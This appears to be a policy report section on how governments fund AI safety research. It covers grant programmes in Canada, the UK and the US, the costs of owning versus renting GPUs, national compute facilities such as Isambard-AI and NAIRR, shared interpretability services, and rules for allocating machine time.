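Canada has divided its safety money into much smaller amounts. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, to run an independent safety programme. In its first year, CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects.

Ten of these were "Catalyst" projects, which each received C$100,000 for one year to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two were networks, each led from more than one university, which received C$700,000 each (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). One network works on bias against dialects and the other on AI-generated evidence in court.

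CIFAR added four projects through AISI's Alignment Project in February 2026. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A month later, CIFAR announced eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). It had offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years for these projects (CIFAR, 2025).

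These awards are a reasonable way to bring many kinds of researcher into a young field, and because universities remain the employers, little is lost when an award ends. But C$100,000 would not pay for an engineer and a postdoc, let alone the computing in the training experiment. CIFAR had committed roughly C$4 million to C$5 million to these projects by March 2026, so it could still afford one or two engineering teams with the remaining money.

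### New independent laboratories

An independent laboratory can set its own salaries and hire engineers outside university pay grades, but it needs a board, accounts, contracts and a building before it can do any research.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, tried to create a research team with a single grant of £18 million. *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered the grant as part of a £59 million programme on AI systems with measurable safety guarantees. ARIA (2024) wanted a British organisation that could recruit leading machine learning researchers and had strong governance to keep its decisions in the public interest.

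ARIA cancelled the plan in November 2025 before choosing a team. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director said that he probably would not have selected a team, and that he now expected many of the capabilities the laboratory was meant to develop to arrive soon without it. ARIA was right to stop if he believed that, but 15 months had passed since it asked for expressions of interest. Setting up a new organisation takes so long that a funder should give it a broad purpose that will still matter when the technology changes, such as testing whether safeguards work.

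The NSF is trying independent laboratories on a much larger scale. It plans to spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on X-Labs, whose teams receive money as they reach milestones. The NSF says the teams work full time and control their own operations. AI safety was not among the five topics the agency had announced by September 2026, but it was asking for suggestions for more.

Milestone payments make it easy for a funder to stop supporting a failing project, but a laboratory with one funder and no reserves may have to dismiss good staff because an experiment ran late. For a team of 20 paid $150,000 a year each, six months of pay is $1.5 million. The funder should set that amount aside at the start.

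Funding an existing non-profit avoids much of the delay of assembling a team. NSF chose the Allen Institute for AI, which already employed people who train models, to lead a project building open AI models for science. NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. A safety funder could do the same, though it should be wary of letting a chip company supply half the budget.

### A government team

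A government can employ researchers itself instead of awarding grants. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, despite lower pay. It offers them computing power and priority access to leading models, which few universities can match. This suggests that pay matters less when a public body can offer work that is hard to find elsewhere, although AISI does not say how many candidates turned it down or how long its staff stay.

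A permanent team of 100 people at £112,500 each costs about £11 million a year, excluding computing, which is a little over twice BOLD's average annual budget. Such a team can test a new model within days and give ministers confidential advice. A company may also show a government agency things it would not show a university.

The disadvantage of a government team is that ministers are entitled to change its priorities. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards security and crime. After such a change, researchers whose problem is no longer a priority need another employer to continue their work. A government team is therefore a good choice for testing closed models, but it should not be a country's only large safety laboratory.

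### Whether larger teams do better research

The best-known evidence on team size favours small teams, at least for new ideas. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced the work it built on:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

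For a given paper, A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and C is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The score is (A − B) / (A + B + C), which ranges from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 120 cite only the references, the score is 40 divided by 200, or 0.2. A high score means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point.

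Wu, Wang and Evans found that papers fell by about 70 percentiles in the ranking by disruption as team size increased from one author to 50. The pattern remained when they compared papers by the same author. Larger teams' papers tended to receive more citations, and they more often developed ideas that other people had already started.

Later researchers have found serious problems with the measure. Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a paper whose references are missing from the database gets the highest possible score, because no later paper can be counted as citing those references. Petersen and colleagues argued that longer reference lists push scores down, and that the relationship with team size looks different after allowing for this. Most papers score close to zero, so a large fall in the ranking can reflect a tiny change in the score.

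Even a perfect measure of disruption would be little help in deciding whether to fund a laboratory of 30 people, because the study counted names on a paper, and a laboratory that size can publish papers by three authors who share its engineers. Disruption is also a doubtful goal for much safety research. If a team tests a known safeguard on a model ten times larger, later papers that cite the test will also cite the original safeguard, so the test will get a low score even though it may be more useful to a regulator than a new idea.

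Fortin and Currie reported in 2013 that the impact of Canadian scientists rose only weakly with their funding, and concluded that many smaller grants would achieve more than a few large ones. They studied fields such as chemistry and ecology, where half a grant often pays for half as much research, whereas half the computing needed for a training run may produce nothing useful. Their finding is therefore a good argument against giving large awards to groups whose experiments could be small, but not against funding the few experiments that must be large.

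### Concentration and room for small groups

Large awards leave less money for everyone else. Allen and Taufer see evidence of this in the NSF's 20 per cent drop in new grants in the 2025 financial year, when its total funding held steady. They may be right, but paying for more grants in full at the start would also reduce the number of new grants, even if the teams were no larger. The fall in the NSF's funding rate overstates the drop in grants, because applications must have risen by nearly 10 per cent. Even if the number of grants had stayed the same, the rate would have dropped to about 24 per cent.

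Allen and Taufer's figures on university spending are better evidence. Among 57 American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while it stayed almost flat at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The survey leaves out departments that don't award doctorates, which probably spend even less.

Funding for the British laboratories is also concentrated. Only five universities share the £60 million, and Oxford and UCL belong to both laboratories. EPSRC barred researchers from joining more than one bid, but the timetable favoured groups that already had partners. The government announced the call on 4 March 2026, universities had to declare their interest by 16 March, and applications closed on 31 March. A group without existing partners could hardly have found them in time. Giving three months' notice would have meant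 only a short delay for a six-year programme.

Small groups need their own competition, because a panel comparing a professor's idea with a 30-person laboratory will usually find the laboratory more convincing. A separate UKRI call offers up to £10 million over two years for speculative research on making AI systems explainable, a topic much closer to safety than the two laboratories' remit.

Small projects can also make large ones cheaper. One of CIFAR's C$165,000 awards went to Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, who is working on estimating failure rates too low to observe in ordinary testing. In the agent evaluation, measuring whether a safeguard halved the rate of a rare failure took 94,000 runs and $235,000 in tokens. A statistical method that needed half as many runs would save about as much on one such comparison as Jiang's grant provides in its first year.

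Small groups will still sometimes need an engineer. Three of them could apply together for one post, at a cost of $50,000 a year each. A funder could also require each large laboratory to give a tenth of its engineers' time to outside groups. The funder would choose the groups, so that the laboratory doesn't just help its friends. A laboratory with ten engineers would then give outsiders the equivalent of one full-time engineer.

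## Building and running shared computing facilities

A team with its own engineers still needs GPUs. A government that funds several teams can let each find its own, or it can set up one facility for all of them. For a shared facility, the government can buy a machine, rent capacity from cloud companies, or do both. Sharing usually keeps the GPUs busier, because one team can run experiments while another analyses its results.

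### What an owned GPU-hour costs

To compare buying with renting, an official needs the cost of an hour that somebody really uses:

cost per useful GPU-hour = (purchase + power + staff + support) ÷ (processors × hours × share used)

The costs and the hours both cover the machine's whole working life. The share used is the fraction of that time for which researchers have the GPUs. It differs from utilisation in a training estimate, because a researcher who keeps four GPUs all afternoon to study one answer counts as using all four.

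Isambard-AI, the main machine in the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), cost £225 million to build, and the government is paying another £75 million to run it for five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. Its 5,448 processors can provide at most 239 million GPU-hours in that time, so each GPU-hour would cost £1.26 if the machine were always full. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that it runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity. At 90 per cent, a GPU-hour costs £1.40, or about $1.86.

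Electricity probably accounts for much of the running budget. The machine uses 5 megawatts, according to eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer*. At an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost £44 million over five years, leaving about £6 million a year for staff, repairs and support.

Small clusters cost more per GPU-hour because engineers' salaries are spread over fewer GPUs. Two engineers, each paid $150,000 a year, together add about 54 cents to the cost of every GPU-hour on a 64-GPU cluster that is always busy. The same two engineers would add less than a cent on Isambard-AI.

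### When owning beats renting

Owning is cheaper once researchers use more than a certain share of the machine's time:

break-even share = cost per GPU-hour at full use ÷ rental price per GPU-hour

The table applies this to Isambard-AI at three of the rental prices given earlier: $3.50, the rate in the worked budgets; $2.74, for completed rentals in October 2026; and $2.35, for one-year contracts in March 2026. Its assumptions are running costs of £15 million a year and an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

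| Working life | Cost per hour at 90% use | Break-even if renting costs $3.50 | Break-even at $2.74 | Break-even at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | £2.10 | 72% | 92% | Renting is always cheaper |
| Four years | £1.66 | 57% | 73% | 85% |
| Five years | £1.40 | 48% | 61% | 71% |

The last column is the fairest comparison for a national machine, since nobody would rent 5,000 GPUs for years at the on-demand rate. It also allows for falling prices. Rents that started at $3.50 and fell by 20 per cent a year would average $2.35 over five years. A government that buys a machine fixes its price for years, so it overpays if rents fall quickly and saves money if they rise, as they did in 2026.

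The calculation understates the cost of owning because it leaves out interest on the money the government pays for the machine at the start. Interest at 4.5 per cent would raise the hourly cost by about a tenth and the five-year break-even in the last column from 71 to 79 per cent. But the running costs may include people who help researchers with their code. That would make owning look too expensive relative to renting, because a funder that rents GPUs has to pay for that help as well.

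A national machine at 90 per cent use still costs less than renting if it lasts five years, while a university cluster with the same costs at 40 per cent use is more expensive than renting at every price in the table. The main advantage of a shared facility is therefore that many groups together can keep it busy. A government should be reluctant to buy a machine for one laboratory unless that laboratory runs experiments nearly all the time.

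The choice between owning and renting depends on availability and demand as well as cost. During the GPU shortage of 2026, renters often could not find even a modest cluster, while owners could keep using their machines. Renting is safer for a new programme that can't predict its demand, because computing time is lost if its own facility sits half empty for the first year.

### How long a machine lasts

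Governments usually plan for AI hardware to last three to five years, because parts fail more often as they age, the manufacturer's support contract ends, and newer chips do more work with the same electricity. As the table shows, cutting Isambard-AI's life from five years to three would raise the cost of an hour of computing by half.

Once a government has paid for a machine, keeping it is cheap. At 90 per cent use, another year of power, staff and support would cost about 35p per GPU-hour. An old machine can still run small models and agent tests at that price, so replacing it just because it has fallen in the rankings would be wasteful. Replacement is much easier to justify when the site has no spare electricity, because new chips could do several times as much work on the same grid connection.

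Buyers also lose part of a chip's best years while they choose a supplier and prepare a building. Bristol did both unusually quickly. It had neither a data centre nor an operating team when it began work in late 2023, and it launched the machine less than two years later, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The grid operator installed the power connection in three weeks (Jones, 2025, *Britain’s Isambard-AI supercomputer comes online with new grid connection*). A government that expects a normal public building project to take four years should not order the chips at the start.

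### Combining the two

For most national programmes, it is best to own enough GPUs for the steady demand and rent the rest. Suppose safety teams need 1,000 GPUs all year and another 1,000 for a quarter of it. At Isambard-AI's five-year cost per GPU, owning all 2,000 would cost £22 million a year, with half of them idle for nine months. Owning 1,000 and renting the other 1,000 when needed, at $3.50 an hour each, would cost about £17 million. Renting everything at that price would cost £29 million.

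The official should therefore ask how busy the next GPU would be, rather than the whole machine. In the example, the second thousand owned GPUs would be in use only 25 per cent of the time, which is below the 48 per cent break-even, even though the average for all 2,000 would be 63 per cent.

Researchers who move work between the two have to prepare their software twice, and cloud providers often charge for moving data out. Agent tests and other short jobs suit rented GPUs because they produce little data. The interpretability study described earlier, with 65 terabytes of recorded activity, should stay in one place.

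### How the UK is expanding its AI Research Resource

The UK government has mostly bought machines so far. It put £250 million into the first stage of AIRR, which covered Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine at Cambridge with 1,024 Intel GPUs (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). It will have invested about £350 million in the two machines by 2030, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

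In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, for over £1 billion. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations per second. DSIT expects its yearly investment to pass £300 million in 2029, so much of the new capacity may arrive late in the decade.

Most researchers will find the machines slower than these figures imply. Isambard-AI provides nearly all of the 21 exaFLOPS, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each processor. That is almost four times the peak for ordinary 16-bit training. The government appears to have counted 8-bit arithmetic and used the doubled peak speed that Nvidia advertises.

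The budget looks tight as well. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per AI exaFLOPS. If £1 billion has to pay for another 399, each can cost only £2.5 million, less than a quarter as much. Chips will improve by 2030, and DSIT hopes that private partners will design, build and possibly operate some of the machines. But the government could also reach 420 AI exaFLOPS on paper by counting 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips do even faster but few training runs use.

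A target measured in completed work would be harder to inflate. UKRI plans to publish a library of real research jobs for testing machines before it buys them. If the library includes a fine-tuning run, an agent test and a job that records a model's internal activity, safety researchers can see how much each purchase helps their work.

DSIT plans to use dedicated machines mainly for training, and cloud capacity for sudden peaks in demand, inference and work that researchers can spread across many servers. This is close to the division implied by the break-even calculation. In July 2026 the government added a call for cloud access to its guidance, according to the change log for *AI Research Resource* (2026).

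The government is also buying from more than one chipmaker. DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million for a sixfold expansion at Cambridge with AMD's MI355X chips. *AI Research Resource* now lists a Cambridge machine called Zenith, presumably the result of this expansion, and no longer mentions Dawn. Using several suppliers gives the government more bargaining power and some protection against shortages, although safety groups will need help adapting software written for Nvidia chips.

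### Demand and value

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and applicants to every call for access requested more computing time than was offered, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The university lists AI safety among the research subjects, alongside dementia, air pollution and dairy cattle.

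London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, was a little more cautious. Salmon reports that it found capacity had met demand during the study period, but new allocations, especially to start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund, were beginning to use up the spare capacity. It called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". About two fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

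Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without it. If that is accurate, the machine has very high additionality, meaning most of the research happened because of the public money. But people who receive free computing have a good reason to say they need it. A better test would be to compare what successful applicants did with what similar applicants did after narrowly missing out.

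Forecasts of national demand are less useful for deciding how much to build. According to Salmon, another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that British users now need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of current demand. The two figures cannot refer to the same thing, because 15 per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours and Isambard-AI can provide only 48 million a year. The 15 per cent probably describes how respondents to Technopolis's survey, whose invitations favoured existing users of national machines, get their computing. A safety funder would learn more by adding up its own applicants' requests.

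### Who controls the machine

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, and a UKRI committee decides who gets time on it. Olson reports that about three quarters of the time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones. DSIT is keeping the same division of responsibilities for a future AIRR machine that combines different types of chip. Under DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, the host is responsible for the site, its security and its reliability, and the department controls the access policy.

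It makes sense for a university to run the machine and for the government to allocate time on it. A university that did both would be tempted to favour its own researchers, and civil servants generally lack the skills to maintain the hardware. However, ministers can change the machine's purpose without consulting its users, so safety teams that depend on AIRR would benefit from a published agreement that sets their share for a fixed term.

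DSIT has already made AISI a promise of this kind. It guarantees dedicated access for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and analysing the most serious risks. AISI decides how to use the time, so it can start testing a new model without first applying to a committee. The promise does not specify a number of hours, though, which matters when the machine is full. At 90 per cent use, each 1 per cent of Isambard-AI provides about 430,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for six of the training experiments described earlier.

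The guarantee also covers only AISI. A university group that wants to check AISI's findings has to compete with cancer research and language start-ups for computing time. DSIT could fix this by giving AISI's outside grantees a smaller guaranteed share and having an independent panel divide it.

A private company that runs a public machine can see which jobs run on it and when, so it should not operate the part that researchers use to test the company's own models or those of a close partner. The contract should also specify who may read the logs.

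### Machines that expire together

DSIT warned in its 2025 roadmap that UK public research computing faced a "cliff-edge", with most systems reaching the end of their lives within 18 months. The warning covered the country's research machines in general rather than AIRR, whose main machine had only just opened. When old machines close at the same time, researchers face a gap in access, and the government has to fund several replacements in the same budget.

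DSIT has promised multi-year funding and regular replacement of machines, but the next group may repeat the pattern. UKRI is spending £76 million on four new national machines at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London. According to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*, the money pays for the equipment and for expert service up to 2031. The five years of funding for Isambard-AI's running costs end at about the same time.

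A facility with 10,000 GPUs that each last five years can avoid this by replacing 2,000 every year. Its budget stays fairly level, its researchers always have some recent chips, and it never loses more than a fifth of its capacity at once. But one tightly coupled job can't easily use GPUs of five different ages, so the largest run is limited to about 2,000 GPUs. That limit would seriously restrict a company training a frontier model, but it hardly matters for safety research, because even the training experiment used only 64 GPUs at a time.

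### The US National AI Research Resource

The US government started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) to connect researchers with computers, data and models that other organisations already had, rather than building a large machine first. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with contributions from government agencies and companies. According to NSF, the pilot now has more than 25 private partners.

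Gil and Jha list advancing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" among the NAIRR pilot's original goals, along with innovation, capacity and a wider range of talent. The current goals on NSF's page begin with faster AI discovery and a larger workforce, and end with AI interpretability, security and trust. Interpretability is a more specific aim than safety, and public computing can support it. But listing it as a goal does not reserve any computing hours for it, and NAIRR also serves agriculture, medicine and teaching.

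The pilot has reached many people even though it owns few computing resources. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and the total has since grown to the 900 teams and educators mentioned earlier. These figures count every team with access equally, whether it received a few hours of cloud time or a large allocation.

In September 2026 NSF announced a $35 million award over five years for a NAIRR operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will coordinate the organisations that provide resources, run a single national portal, train and support users, and turn the useful parts of the pilot into a permanent service. It will also set up a forum where researchers can say what they need.

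The money comes to $7 million a year. If new teams keep arriving at the pilot's average rate of 360 a year, that is about $19,000 per team, even if nothing is spent on the portal. This would pay for less than seven weeks of an engineer's time. None of the money is for a large new machine. In 2023 the federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR now has a permanent office, but its main funding is still uncertain.

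NAIRR's design has advantages. It could open quickly, it uses computing capacity that might otherwise go unused, and it can offer commercial services that no government owns. But contributors can reduce what they give, which is a particular risk for a safety team testing a contributor's model. NSF could reduce this risk by reserving government machines for tests of its partners' products. The large NSF computing facility led by the Texas centre may make this easier, since it will provide machines for NAIRR users.

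### Europe and Canada

Each of the European Union's AI Factories combines a shared, AI-optimised supercomputer with training, data and advice, and mainly serves start-ups and small companies that have never used a supercomputer. EuroHPC, the partnership that pays for European supercomputers jointly with member countries, had chosen 19 factories by October 2025. It also funds smaller "antennas", which give countries without a factory remote access to one.

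The European Commission and DSIT fund the British antenna, which is based at EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. EPCC's *Pilot-UK AI Factory Antenna* offers training, ready-made software, machine access and consultancy, with a focus on manufacturing, engineering and health. A safety programme could also have one office that helps newcomers from their first question until their computing job runs. It would have to serve different users, because a service for companies adopting AI has little reason to help a professor show that a product is unsafe.

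Canada has funded both the supply of computing and the demand for it. The strategy it announced in December 2024 set aside up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The public supercomputing money included funds to improve existing academic machines while a new one was being built. That is a good use of a small sum, because researchers need machines to work on during the years it takes to build a new one.

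Canada's C$300 million fund lets companies choose where to buy computing power, which avoids the risk of building a public machine that goes unused. University researchers must rely mainly on public facilities. If Canada extended the fund to non-profit safety groups, they could rent GPUs immediately without having to persuade a university to sponsor them.

### What safety work needs besides processors

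A facility with plenty of GPUs can still be of little use to safety researchers if it lacks models for them to study. Downloading models is slow and wasteful if every group does it separately. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A shared library of 100 terabytes could hold several hundred models of different sizes and would cost about $24,000 a year at the storage price used earlier. It should keep old versions, because a researcher who wants to repeat a test from 2026 will need the 2026 model.

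Researchers who study models also need access to the models' internal computations. Most inference services return only text, and their software is so heavily optimised that a researcher can't easily stop it halfway and read the activity at one layer. Bristol plans to add inference services to Isambard-AI, but these will help people who use models more than those who study them unless it also provides a slower version that exposes the internal computations.

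Tests of AI agents need to be isolated from other users' work and from the internet. On an ordinary supercomputer, jobs share storage and a fast network, and users often have internet access so that they can download software. An agent that looks for security weaknesses could reach other people's files or systems outside the facility. It is safer to run each agent in a virtual machine that has no route to the internet and contains imitations of the websites and services in the test. The model runs on separate GPUs and exchanges only text with the virtual machine. The researcher's passwords are kept outside the virtual machine, and a monitor that the agent can't alter records every action and can stop the run.

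Researchers should not all have to build their own sandboxes for testing AI agents, since a mistake by one group could affect every user of the machine. The facility's staff should maintain a standard sandbox and try to break out of it before each major series of tests. DSIT recognises the need for containment in its plan to put AISI's computing in trusted environments, but outside researchers testing similar agents face the same risk.

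Expert support is the hardest part to provide at scale. INCITE usually assigns each consultant at most five projects. At that ratio, Isambard-AI's 1,000 first-year projects would need 200 consultants. At the £112,500 per person assumed earlier, they would cost £22.5 million a year, more than the machine's running budget. The facility therefore has to automate routine support and save its specialists for the projects that need them.

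AIRR has made a good start on the routine work. According to the University of Bristol, its portal sets up accounts, storage and permissions within seconds of approval, and researchers can use common tools such as PyTorch and vLLM. This addresses a complaint reported by Gil and Jha, who found that academics often prefer their own small cluster because they know it will be available and don't have to learn a new system. Many would need some guarantee of service before relying on a national machine.

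### One model for many researchers: the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an American service that lets researchers study the internals of large open-weight models even if they don't have the GPUs to run them. Northeastern University leads it with a $9 million grant from NSF, and the models run on GPUs at the University of Illinois. Researchers send their experiments to the service using a free software library called NNsight.

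A researcher who wants to know whether a certain pattern of activity makes a 70-billion-parameter model more likely to lie would proceed like this:

1. NDIF's staff load the model onto GPUs and leave it running.
2. On a laptop, the researcher writes a short program that contains a question for the model and some instructions. For example, the program might add the suspected pattern to the activity at layer 40 and save the activity at layer 60 and the final answer.
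3. NNsight packages the instructions and sends them to NDIF, where they join a queue with other people's requests.
4. NDIF's software feeds the question into the model. When the calculation reaches layer 40, the software makes the requested change and lets the model continue. At layer 60 it copies the activity.
5. The service returns only the results that the researcher asked to save. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one layer's activity takes about 16 megabytes, so the transfer is quick.
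6. The researcher runs the question again without the added pattern and compares the answers. The change affected one calculation and left the model's parameters alone, so the next person in the queue gets the original model.

A shared service like this saves a lot of computing because groups can use the model in each other's idle time. Twenty groups like the one in the interpretability study, working separately, would use 96,000 GPU-hours for interactive work. A single shared copy on four GPUs, running day and night for the study's 30 weeks, would use about 20,000. Even with a second copy to shorten the queue at busy times, the facility would use less than half as much as the separate groups.

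A shared service of this kind works less well for large recordings. Sending the study's 65 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take six days, so the researchers should analyse the data on machines at the same site. Fine-tuning is also awkward, because a group that changes a model's parameters needs its own copy. A public facility should therefore offer the shared service alongside ordinary allocations, and move a project to an allocation when it needs more than short experiments.

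Sharing a facility also narrows the range of models that researchers study. If the operator hosts four models, most researchers will study those four, and their findings may not hold for other models. A committee of users could choose which models to host, with some GPUs set aside for models that only a few people want.

The same design could help with models that are too dangerous or too valuable to hand out. Researchers could study a model with a planted flaw while its parameters stayed on the facility's machines. In principle, a company could give outsiders this kind of access to a closed model. It would have to limit which recordings of the model's activity they could save, because large numbers of them might reveal how the model works or help someone copy it. The company would also see every experiment, unless a public body ran the service. That body would have to hold the model itself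 and protect it well enough to satisfy the company and keep out foreign governments, which few universities could do.

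## Allocating machine time and setting conditions on its use

Isambard-AI is nearly full, so giving hours to a safety project usually means refusing someone else. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs the machine but is not allowed to grant hours or extend a project, according to its *Applying for Access*. UKRI and the science ministry award most of the hours, through routes that differ in size, speed and who may apply.

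### The UK access routes

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, open all year | Universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | An official |
| Rapid Access, open all year | Small and medium-sized businesses | 20,000 | 3 months | An official |
| Innovator, closing date January 2026 | As for Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Other applicants |
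| AI for Science call | As for Gateway | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | Two appointed experts |
| AI open access call, closed July 2026 | As for Gateway | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Other applicants |

The small routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, are quick. UKRI allocates Gateway hours every fortnight, and a successful team should get access about a month after applying, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. UKRI says Rapid Access takes at most two weeks. On either route, a team that has used more than 90 per cent of its hours can ask once for another 50 per cent.

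Larger awards come through occasional calls. The *AI open access call* had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. That was enough for five projects at the maximum size of 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 160 at the minimum of 50,000. The AI for Science call, which UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* describes, had the same budget but a minimum request of 200,000 GPU-hours. The training experiment described earlier needs 69,000, so it would have been too small for the AI for Science call but large enough for the newer open access call.

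In July 2026 the government also tried giving out cloud credits. Its *Cloud access call* offered about 20 small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 each, enough for roughly 150,000 GPU-hours at $3.50 an hour. Businesses had one week to apply. Evaluators scored applications on national benefit, likely impact, readiness and additionality, and planned a ballot if demand was too high. University safety groups could not apply, although agent tests consist mostly of inference, which the government's plans treat as suitable for cloud capacity.

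### Eligibility and the technical test

Under *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, teams must do their work in Britain and aim to benefit the country. A safety team can usually meet the second condition, for example by testing a model that British hospitals or banks use.

Seniority is a bigger obstacle. The open call required the leader of a university project to be a lecturer or equivalent. A postdoctoral researcher can lead a Gateway project if their contract outlasts it. The Gateway rule is better for safety research, where junior researchers do much of the work, and it still ensures that someone is accountable for the project until it ends.

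Subsidy law adds a condition for businesses and some non-profits. If a small organisation does what UKRI counts as industrial research, computing may make up at most 70 per cent of the project's eligible costs. If 10,000 GPU-hours are worth $35,000, the organisation needs at least $15,000 of other eligible costs. Most safety groups would easily meet this condition because they spend more than that on salaries, but they still have to do the paperwork.

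The UK mainly uses a trial run for the technical test. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, applicants to the Innovator route should already have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they had not, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until the team had shown that its plan was feasible and would scale. This staged release takes less work than a long readiness review and risks few machine hours on a team that can't use them.

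UKRI's example of a test for success was less sensible. It was whether the project had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which in one month means keeping about 14 GPUs busy. A team with wasteful code would pass more easily than one that got the same answer in 4,000 GPU-hours. The pilot measures suggested earlier for each kind of project would be a better test.

### Review by other applicants

In November 2025, UKRI planned to have two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community assess each Innovator proposal. A month later it switched to distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* for the open call, each applicant reviews up to five proposals in three to four weeks, rates them from one to five stars and explains the ratings. Anyone who misses the deadline or scores unfairly has their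 own application disqualified.

Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their rivals. To remove that incentive, UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025) assigns reviewers to different pools from the applicants they assess. Each pool has its own budget, so giving a low score doesn't free any machine hours for the reviewer's own project.

The open call closed on 17 July and projects could start as early as 24 August, less than six weeks later. INCITE takes more than seven months. But the faster process shifts much of the work to the applicants. If each review takes half a day, 100 applicants writing five reviews each would spend a total of 250 working days on them, though most of those applicants may not win machine time.

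Distributed review is also weaker for subjects that few applicants know. A fusion physicist can tell whether a safety proposal is clear, but may not know that current models can already recognise the test it relies on. Other safety researchers would know, but in a small field they are often working on similar ideas, and what they read in a proposal could influence their own work even if they keep it confidential.

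### Ranking and drawing lots

After the reviews, UKRI places each proposal in one of three tiers. It gives hours to the top tier first, then draws lots among middle-tier proposals until the hours run out. It may also draw lots within the top tier if there are too many proposals. Suppose top-tier projects take 5 million of the open call's 8 million hours, and 20 middle-tier projects request 300,000 each. The remaining 3 million hours would cover ten of them, so each would have a 50% chance.

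One argument for drawing lots is that reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality. Suppose one proposal is really half a star better than another, and individual reviewers' scores typically vary by one star around the true quality. The weaker proposal would come out ahead about 31 per cent of the time if two reviewers scored each proposal, and about 21 per cent of the time if five did. A strict ranking would hide this uncertainty. Drawing lots also stops a panel from favouring people it knows when proposals are close.

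Drawing lots makes planning harder, because even a team with a strong proposal can't tell its engineer whether there will be any work. Large requests are also a problem, since a project of 1.4 million hours that is drawn early uses as much machine time as 28 of the smallest projects. A funder could avoid this by holding separate draws for small and large projects. It should also exclude any project that the reviewers considered unsafe or poorly designed, however many hours are left.

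### Releasing hours and taking them back

Winning teams often receive less usable time than the award suggests. BriCS's *Accounting* explains that the portal shows 10,000 GPU-hours as 2,500 node-hours, because each server has four GPUs. The system deducts time for each job based on the largest share it uses of a server's GPUs, ordinary processor cores or memory. A team that runs a model on two GPUs and its agents' virtual computers on all of a server's processor cores therefore uses up four GPUs' worth of time. Teams testing agents should allow for this in their applications, since it could double the time deducted.

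Teams also lose any hours left at the end of a project, and some awards require a minimum level of use each month or quarter to prevent a rush at the end. If projects spread the open call's 8 million hours evenly over a year, they would occupy about 910 GPUs. If they left half the hours until the last two months, they would need 2,740 GPUs at once, which is half the machine.

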